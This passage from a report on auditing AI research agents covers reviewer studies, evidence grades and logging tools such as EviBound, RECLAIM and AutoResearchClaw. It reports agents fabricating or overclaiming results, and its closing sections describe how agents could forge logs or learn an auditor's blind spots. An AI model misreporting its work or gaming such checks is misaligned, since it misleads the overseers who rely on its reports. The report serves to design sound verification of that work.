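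| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. This is partly because of how Luo and colleagues built the test. The agents had not leaked any test data, so the researchers inserted that fault by editing the code and logs. If they left the paper unchanged, no reader could have found the leak from it. The low scores are therefore mainly due to evidence missing from the paper, which a more capable auditor would lack too.

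Access to the files was not enough for a reliable audit either. The auditor detected 78% of the faults but raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If 10 projects in 100 had a particular fault, the auditor would correctly flag about eight of them, along with 27 sound ones. A newer model would probably do better. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code for AI-generated papers. But the auditor always received the two together, so these scores don't show how much each contributed.

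### Experts who knew the problem

A human expert may notice more in a paper than a general-purpose language model does. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the original authors, who were unusually well-informed reviewers, to grade the results. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and internet access for each question.

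The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, and the reviewers objected mainly to their reasoning and choice of experiments. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". He could see the error without the logs, because the paper's conclusion was much broader than its experiments.

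The agents' own reviews had already raised many of the same objections. For these reviews, another copy of the model read only the finished PDF and filled in a NeurIPS review form:

| Project | Original author's objection | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | A few failed signals don't show that none can work | Six failed statistics don't rule out an advantage |
| Tables | The paper makes no original positive contribution | The methods are standard and the result is largely expected |
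| Personas | The main traits appear hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
| Personas | One measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of wordiness |

Across fifteen rounds of revision, the self-reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents ran some more checks, but they mostly responded to fundamental criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again with a better design. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their external reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

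A caveat can make a claim more accurate, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. An agent that changes "the new loss function raises accuracy" to "the new loss function may raise accuracy in the setting tested" gives critics less to object to, but still hasn't shown whether the loss function works.

The self-reviewer may also be worse at judging papers than its reviews suggest. It mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed the most serious faults among many minor ones. Because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it can distinguish bad research from good or rejects nearly everything.

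Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the failures were specific to one model. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found and used a dataset with a real change in the data, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. The AI reviewers again rejected its drafts.

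The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months developing their own answers to the same questions. They were also co-authors of the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. All of this could have made the grades harsher. The agents' self-reviews agreed with the graders, which makes bias a less likely explanation for the rejections, but two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail.

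The study also doesn't test whether experts can spot false results. Kirgis and colleagues examined the code and the raw model calls and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more convincing. Subagents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The final drafts that the original authors reviewed therefore contained weak arguments but none of those false results.

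### Running the code

Some reviewing systems now test claims by running the code behind a paper. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, describe one that works in five steps:

1. A language model lists the paper's checkable claims and the passage that each comes from.
2. Several agents compare the claims with earlier literature, rework the mathematics, check the described method against the code, and look for unfair comparisons and missing ablations.
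3. If only a run can settle a claim, another agent runs the released code. It can repair file paths or software packages in up to three rounds, but it must not change the experiment.
4. The result counts as evidence only if the run used the same data, metric and model as the claim.
5. The system labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. People decide whether to accept the paper.

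The fourth step guards against accepting a matching number from the wrong measurement, such as validation accuracy reported as test accuracy.

Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers, 52 of them AI-generated. It identified 76.4% of the faulty or doubtful claims and wrongly labelled 6.8% as supported. Codex wrongly labelled 15.3% as supported, and a single call to a language model wrongly labelled 29.6%. Codex could also run code, so that ability alone doesn't explain FactReview's advantage. In a separate test with 36 papers, human reviewers found an average of 9.4 problems per paper with FactReview's reports and 5.6 without them, and the reports cut reviewing time by 74%.

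These figures measure agreement with people's judgments of the claims, since nobody knew the true number of errors in each paper. FactReview's software produced the first list of claims, which the annotators then corrected. This may have slightly favoured FactReview.

FactReview had 60 minutes per paper, including running code. It retrains a model only when the claim is central and retraining fits the budget. Otherwise, it evaluates existing models or analyses existing results. Re-evaluating a saved model can expose a misreported score, but it can't show that the score came from a lucky training run. Even a full rerun can repeat the original mistake if the code contains a faulty scorer or a poorly tuned baseline.

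FactReview treats a new result as inconsistent when it differs from the reported one by clearly more than the variation reported in the paper. It has little basis for this comparison when a paper has no error bars, as with the AI Scientist manuscripts from Siegen.

### Missing ablations in 150 logs

A careful reader can often notice that a paper is missing an ablation, but can't tell from the paper alone whether the agent never ran it or ran it and left out a disappointing result.

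*Act As a Real Researcher* includes a task in which an AI system must find missing ablations among 150 experiment logs. The task concerns the difference between an ablation that was run but left out of the paper and one that was never run. In a hypothetical case, a paper credits component B with a gain of 2 points but gives no result for the system without B. If the logs contain a run without B that scored just as well, the gain had another cause, and the omission made B look useful. If they contain no such run, B's contribution is unknown. If the log of that run were deleted, the first case would look like the second.

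Frontier models cannot yet do this sort of routine research work reliably. The benchmark has 82 handmade tasks, many meant to be easy for a human researcher and hard for an agent. Claude Opus 4.7 with a simple harness did best of the 16 combinations of model and software tested, succeeding on 68.3% of tasks, compared with 62.2% for the same model in Claude Code. These averages cover all the tasks, so they don't show how well the models handle the ablation logs.

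### Which errors are visible

A careful reader can judge whether the evidence in a paper would support its conclusion if every statement about the experiments were true. Testing those statements requires the files, and measuring the size or cause of a gain often requires new runs:

| Error | In the paper | In the code and logs | What a new run adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one run per method | Visible if the paper gives the number of runs | Visible | Shows whether the gain holds on new seeds |
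| Conclusion broader than the experiments | Visible | Visible | Tests the untried cases |
| Missing ablation | Often visible | Shows whether the agent ran it | Supplies the result |
| Undertuned baseline | Visible only if the paper describes the tuning | Often visible | Measures the effect of proper tuning |
| Number from the wrong run | Visible only if it conflicts with another figure | Usually visible | Rarely needed |
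| Described method missing from the code | Hidden | Visible | Shows what the method would have done |
| Test examples in the training data | Usually hidden | Visible if the data are available | Measures the score on clean data |
| Best of many runs reported | Hidden unless disclosed | Visible if the logs are complete | Removes the selection effect |
| Bug in the scorer | Hidden unless the score is implausible | Visible to a careful inspector | Needs a corrected scorer |

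Reviewers can spot signs of a hidden error from the paper mainly when a score is implausible, as when the random-sampling result made an MLR-Bench reviewer suspicious. A smaller false gain, like the 2.0 points claimed for the invented loss function, doesn't look suspicious.

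## What evidence would make an agent's account of its own gains checkable?

Many of the errors that reviewers miss are visible in the code and logs, but only if the agent saved those files in a usable form. A long search leaves thousands of files, and piecing the research together from them may take a reader nearly as much effort as the agent spent. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on agents that search and summarise literature, therefore calls an agent auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them.

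Under the same definition, a system fails if reviewers have to re-run its experiments. That rule is sensible for claims about what a cited paper found, but improvement claims are harder to check because the log of a single run doesn't show how much of the gain was luck. An agent can still meet the definition if it does repeated runs in advance and saves the results where it can't alter them, so that reviewers only have to read them.

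### Five grades of evidence

"This run scored 73.0" needs much less evidence than "The new loss function raises accuracy." A workable standard can therefore grade the evidence and limit the claim to match:

| Grade | Strongest claim allowed | What the agent must save | Who checks | Error excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Traceable number | "This run scored 73.0" | The run's code, settings, seed and raw output, linked to the sentence | A program, plus someone who reads the script behind the main numbers | Fabricated and misattributed numbers |
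| 2. Fair comparison | "It scored higher than a properly tuned baseline" | Every tuning trial for both methods, with data, training time and model size | A reviewer with the files | Weak or unequal baselines |
| 3. Confirmed gain | "It is better by about this much" | The finished program, the number of earlier attempts and every confirmation run | Someone other than the agent, who picks the seeds and starts the runs | Lucky seeds and selection effects |
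| 4. Isolated cause | "The loss function contributed this much" | Repeated runs with and without the named change, and both versions of the code | A reviewer who compares the two programs | Misattributed gains |
| 5. Independent reproduction | "The result holds outside the agent's own set-up" | Data, code and instructions that work without the agent | Another team with its own scoring program | Faulty scorers and quirks of one machine |

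The separate requirements come from existing work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker covers part of the first grade, the fixed conditions in MLS-Bench cover much of the second, and the aerospace system's fresh seeds cover part of the third. Ablations and reproductions are standard scientific practice. No source combines these requirements in this order, so the five grades and the rule tying each to a permitted claim are this report's synthesis.

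A claim has to pass the grades in order, because rerunning an experiment with the same lucky seed only reproduces the lucky result. The fifth grade requires a new scoring program because reusing the original would reproduce any errors in it.

### Linking a number to its run

Most existing tools work on the first grade. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format in which every claim in a paper has its own record. Its main example is an agent that reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points when its log shows a smaller gain or none.

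1. The system gives the experiment log and the draft paper an identifier each, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes.
2. It extracts the sentence about 4.2 points from the draft and stores it as a claim.
3. It links the claim to the experiment log, and to the exact row and value in the results.
4. A checker compares the claimed value with the logged one, finds a mismatch and marks the claim "unsupported".

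A reviewer can then list all the unsupported claims without reading the agent's thousands of messages. Entries are never removed from the log, so if the agent corrects a claim, the original and its failed check remain. Yin and colleagues also want the log to keep rejected candidates and failed replications, which a reader needs to judge selection effects.

Some evidence suggests that such links help. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which introduces a research agent that keeps linked records, took 50 claims from each of three agents and altered 25 of them to inflate the results. An auditing agent using DiscoveryAgent's records was better at finding the altered claims than a coding agent using the other two agents' records, where the evidence existed but was scattered across separate experiments. The developers tested their own system, and the different auditors may explain some of the difference.

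Other systems refuse to report a result that lacks a record. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes one in which the agent must submit a contract before each experiment that names the run, the metrics and the files it will produce. An approval gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders. After the experiment, a verification gate queries MLflow, a common program for tracking experiments, to confirm that the run exists, that it finished and that the files are there.

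Chen tested the system on eight short tasks, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet once on each. Without the gates, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks but had the required evidence for none of them. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. The gates increased the total run time from 24 to 26 minutes.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The version without gates didn't have to log anything in MLflow, so a missing record doesn't prove that the agent skipped the work. The final test also checked for the same things as the verification gate, so a system with that gate was very unlikely to fail it. The case studies describe the verification gate correctly blocking two false claims after the experiments had run, although Chen says that both got through and argues that the gate alone is therefore insufficient. In those cases, the approval gate's main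 benefit was catching a faulty plan earlier.

EviBound also checks that a run took place more thoroughly than what the run found. Metric checks are optional and only require a value within a range, and the sample contract accepts any validation loss from 0 to 5. One of Chen's examples of a false claim is a reported accuracy of 94.3% when the results file records 76.2%. The gate would not catch this error if the contract set no range for accuracy or set one that included 76.2%.

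### A registry of measured values

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checks the numbers in a draft paper against the system's experimental results. The system stores every value its experiments produce, including averages, standard deviations and the result for each seed, in a registry that the writing agent can read but can't change. The agent also receives tables that the system has already filled in. A program then extracts every number from the finished draft and looks for it in the registry under the same experimental condition. The system rejects the paper if an unmatched number appears in the abstract, experiments or results, and replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder.

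Liu and colleagues tested the registry by running the system without it on ten topics, keeping the best of three attempts at each. The number of papers that scored at least 5 out of 10 rose from three to five, but when the researchers checked those five by hand, they found that three contained values that appeared in no measurement record. Removing the registry therefore made the system look more successful, although only two of the five papers were free of unrecorded values.

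The developers did this audit themselves, and a change from three to five papers out of ten could easily be chance. The unrecorded values are better evidence than the change in scores because the developers found them in particular papers. These values show that the scoring did not reliably penalise numbers without a source.

The registry can't show whether a recorded number is informative. On one topic, the system compared eight cross-validation strategies and got exactly zero bias for all of them. The zeros were real measurements, so they passed the check, but the experiment had failed to distinguish the strategies. The system had already been instructed to do a small pilot run and give a warning if every condition scored the same. The problem went away in a version where a person told the system to check whether the strategies gave different results. The e-fold experiment at Siegen failed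 in much the same way.

### Equal treatment and fresh runs

The second and third grades require more computing time, and few systems enforce them fully. ScientistTwo, a Google agent that tries to improve on published methods, has several of the necessary parts. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report that it succeeded for 86 of 107 papers, with an average relative improvement of 25.2%.

ScientistTwo begins by reproducing the published method on part of the benchmark. A critic agent compares each new idea's score with this reproduced score, and both scores come from the same environment. If an idea does well, the system tests it on the full benchmark, where the critic instead compares its score with the one in the original paper. A difference in software, hardware or data processing could then look like an improvement.

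The tuning is also uneven. When an idea looks promising but doesn't yet beat the baseline, another agent adjusts its settings and code for several rounds. The pipeline overview lists no such rounds for the baseline. The 86 successes therefore show how often the system beat a reference score, which is a weaker result than beating an equally tuned baseline.

ScientistTwo keeps generating ideas until enough of them succeed, then selects the best. The selected idea's score includes some luck, so reaching the third grade would require confirmation runs of both methods on seeds the agent didn't choose.

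The system then runs ablations and revises the method if it can't cleanly separate the contributions of the components. This is good practice, but it creates a new program, so confirmation runs of the old one don't apply. It takes fewer runs to make all such revisions first and then run the final program, the baseline and the version without the named change on the same set of fresh seeds, because those runs can be used for both the third and fourth grades.

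### Reproduction by another agent

Few agent systems have reached the fifth grade. Among the nine most autonomous systems in their survey, Ding and colleagues found only one whose loop included an externally validated check, and it predates language-model agents. Seven others only re-ran experiments mechanically. (The survey's two coders agreed less often about autonomy than about whether a system had released its code.)

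Other agents could do some of this work. *RECLAIM*, which tested four agents on the main results of 100 machine-learning papers written by people, gives some indication of how well. Its makers at the University of Illinois and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications did not develop the agents, so the evaluation is more independent than the developers' tests above.

Each run produces a bundle containing the commands, software versions, code changes and output logs. The agent also fills in a form listing every measurement, the evidence for it and a single command that reproduces the number. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audits the bundle and is instructed to treat the agent's report as unverified. It traces each number to the run that produced it and can recalculate scores from the saved output. If it finds a serious violation, such as a number copied from the paper, a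 fixed rule sets the grade to zero.

In 400 attempts, the agents claimed 128 successful reproductions and the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overclaimed, reporting 43 successes when the auditor confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underclaimed, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. An agent's own verdict is therefore a poor guide to whether it succeeded, even when it claims few successes.

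Human graders who hadn't seen the auditor's scores also graded the runs. Measured against their judgments of which results counted as reproduced, the auditor had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the auditor's confirmations that the graders accepted with the share of the graders' confirmations that the auditor found, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. The auditor is accurate enough to be useful, though it still made mistakes.

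A failed reproduction by one of these agents is weak evidence against the original claim. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, and the best rate for papers without code was 15%. In 76 of the attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the permitted range, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent, the seed or the hardware was responsible. A successful reproduction is more informative, provided that the reproducing agent measured the number itself. In nine of the attempts, the agent reported a number that came with the authors' files.

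### The invented claim, grade by grade

The invented claim about the loss function passes the first grade. Most of its gain then disappears:

| Check | New method | Baseline | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the numbers | 73.0 | 71.0 | 2.0 |
| Tune the baseline | 73.0 | 71.3 | 1.7 |
| Train the baseline for as long | 73.0 | 72.2 | 0.8 |
| Run the new method on fresh seeds | 72.4 | 72.2 | 0.2 |

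After the last check, the two programs differ only in their loss functions, so the loss function accounts for the remaining 0.2 points. That figure is exact because the example is invented, but a real agent would have to estimate it from noisy runs.

By the formula from Zeng and colleagues, for an 80% chance of detecting 0.2 points when the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5, each program needs

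15.7 × 0.5² / 0.2² ≈ 98 runs.

With the example's smaller standard deviation of 0.4, the required number of seeds is about 63. With 32 seeds, the expected difference is two standard errors from zero, and the test would detect it only about half the time.

Suppose the agent can run only ten seeds for each program. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval extends about 0.38 points either way, so a measured gain of 0.2 could reflect anything from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 0.6. If the true gain were 0.2, the test would detect it less than one time in five, and the measured gain would usually have to be at least 0.38, nearly twice the true one, to be significant. An agent that reported only significant results would therefore exaggerate the loss function's effect even if it ran the test correctly.

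The agent can still report that the new program as a whole, including its longer training, beats a tuned baseline by 1.1 points. Running each with five seeds would nearly always be enough to detect a difference of that size. A report that matched the evidence would attribute most of the gain to longer training and describe the loss function's effect as uncertain.

### Experiments designed to break the claim

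An agent that has proposed a loss function has little reason to look for a better baseline. In the April position paper *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents should mainly search for ways a claim could fail, and that a result is incomplete without the best available attempt to refute it. Researchers always knew such tests were valuable, but they took time. If an agent can now produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce an attempted refutation just as easily, so there is less excuse for leaving one out.

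Fa and Culjak use US health survey data to illustrate the problem. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods. The first agent reported that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.068 lower. The second found essentially no relationship.

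These results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. The second agent reported its estimate per single nanomole. Converted to the same scale, its 95% interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first one found. The experiment still shows that an agent can make the same data look like a discovery or a null result, depending on what it was asked to find.

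The paper is about observational research, especially in biomedicine, where an agent can reanalyse data but usually can't run a new experiment. Machine-learning agents have an advantage because they can train another model. To check the invented claim, a second agent could try to match 73.0 without the new loss function, using the baseline code and the same tuning budget and training time. It would probably soon find that longer training accounts for much of the gain.

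Such an opponent would need the same supervision as the first agent. If it ran the baseline 20 times and reported the best score, luck alone would add about 0.75 points at the example's standard deviation, enough to hide a real improvement. *RECLAIM* reports that the organisers of a 2026 challenge to reproduce ICML conference papers rechecked every claimed refutation themselves.

A failed attack on a claim is also weak evidence for it if the attacker is bad at finding errors. One remedy is to plant known errors, as *DiscoveryAgent* did, and measure how many the attacker finds. If it finds only a third of the planted baseline errors, its failure to find one in a new claim should give little reassurance.

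### Cost

The first grade takes little extra work, since a program can save settings and outputs as the agent runs. The full set of gates in EviBound added only about 8% to the running time. The *RECLAIM* attempts cost an average of $12.21 each, or $66 per confirmed reproduction, and GPU time made up 78% of the cost.

Isolating a small effect can cost far more. If each training run takes an hour on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour, 98 runs of each of the two programs cost $392. Each run of Amazon's larger recommendation system took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, so 196 runs would occupy those GPUs for between 74 and 155 days. Few people would do that to learn whether a loss function adds 0.2 points, and they shouldn't have to, because the agent can stop at a lower grade and make the smaller claim.

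Only the final candidate needs the checks that take many runs. Ning and colleagues' agents submitted 1,197 trials across their three tasks, and another 196 runs for these checks would have added about 16%. An auditor with many claims to check can also test a random sample. If 15 of 100 claims are false and the auditor thoroughly checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is about 82%. The auditor won't learn which of the unchecked claims are false, but can use the results to decide whether to trust that agent's work without more checking.

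### Agents that learn the checklist

Any fixed standard gives agents a target, and they could easily satisfy some parts of this one dishonestly. Under EviBound, an agent could log a made-up accuracy under a real run identifier, mark the run as finished and save the expected files. Chen describes EviBound as resistant to tampering because an agent can't invent a run identifier without logging something in MLflow, but this doesn't ensure that the logged results are real. In *RECLAIM*, the agents could edit their own command logs and the system had no check to detect it, so the researchers told the auditor to distrust the logs.

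The main protection is to take the records out of the agent's control. A separate program should write the logs, run the scorer and store the results. AutoResearchClaw does this with its registry and scoring functions, which the agent can only read. Seeds and test questions for the confirmation runs should stay hidden from the agent until it has submitted its final program.

The lower grades are easier to cheat because they reward a complete record, which an agent can produce even for a worthless experiment. The third grade depends on how the program performs on seeds chosen after the agent has finished it. The agent can't prepare a lucky result for those seeds, although it can still exploit a fault in the scorer. Training agents against the same auditor for long enough could undermine this protection, because they might learn which errors it overlooks. Changing the auditor and having people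 inspect some of the claims would make this harder, but no checklist can rule it out.

### Human papers fail too

Human researchers also publish gains that would not pass these tests. Lipton and Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that authors often credit a new architecture with gains that come from tuning. None of the published comparisons Zeng and colleagues examined included a variance estimate. *RECLAIM* cites a study by Raff (2019) that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. *RECLAIM* also identifies seven papers whose released files gave a different setting from the one in the text.

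Raff's 64% success rate isn't directly comparable with the agents' 15% on papers without code, because the papers and the definitions of success were different. The other 36% of the claims weren't necessarily false, since a paper can leave out a detail needed to reproduce a true result.

Human failures are a good reason to apply the standard to people as well, but they don't justify exempting agents. A researcher who has worked on a method for a year can often explain a strange number or remember an abandoned run. An agent may have no memory of the work once its session ends, so the record has to contain that information. Agents can also produce weak claims much faster than people can check them.

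An agent can keep such a record more easily than a person can, because a program can save every command as it runs. Ding and colleagues point out that the Robot Scientist project, whose machines tested hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s, already logged its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form.
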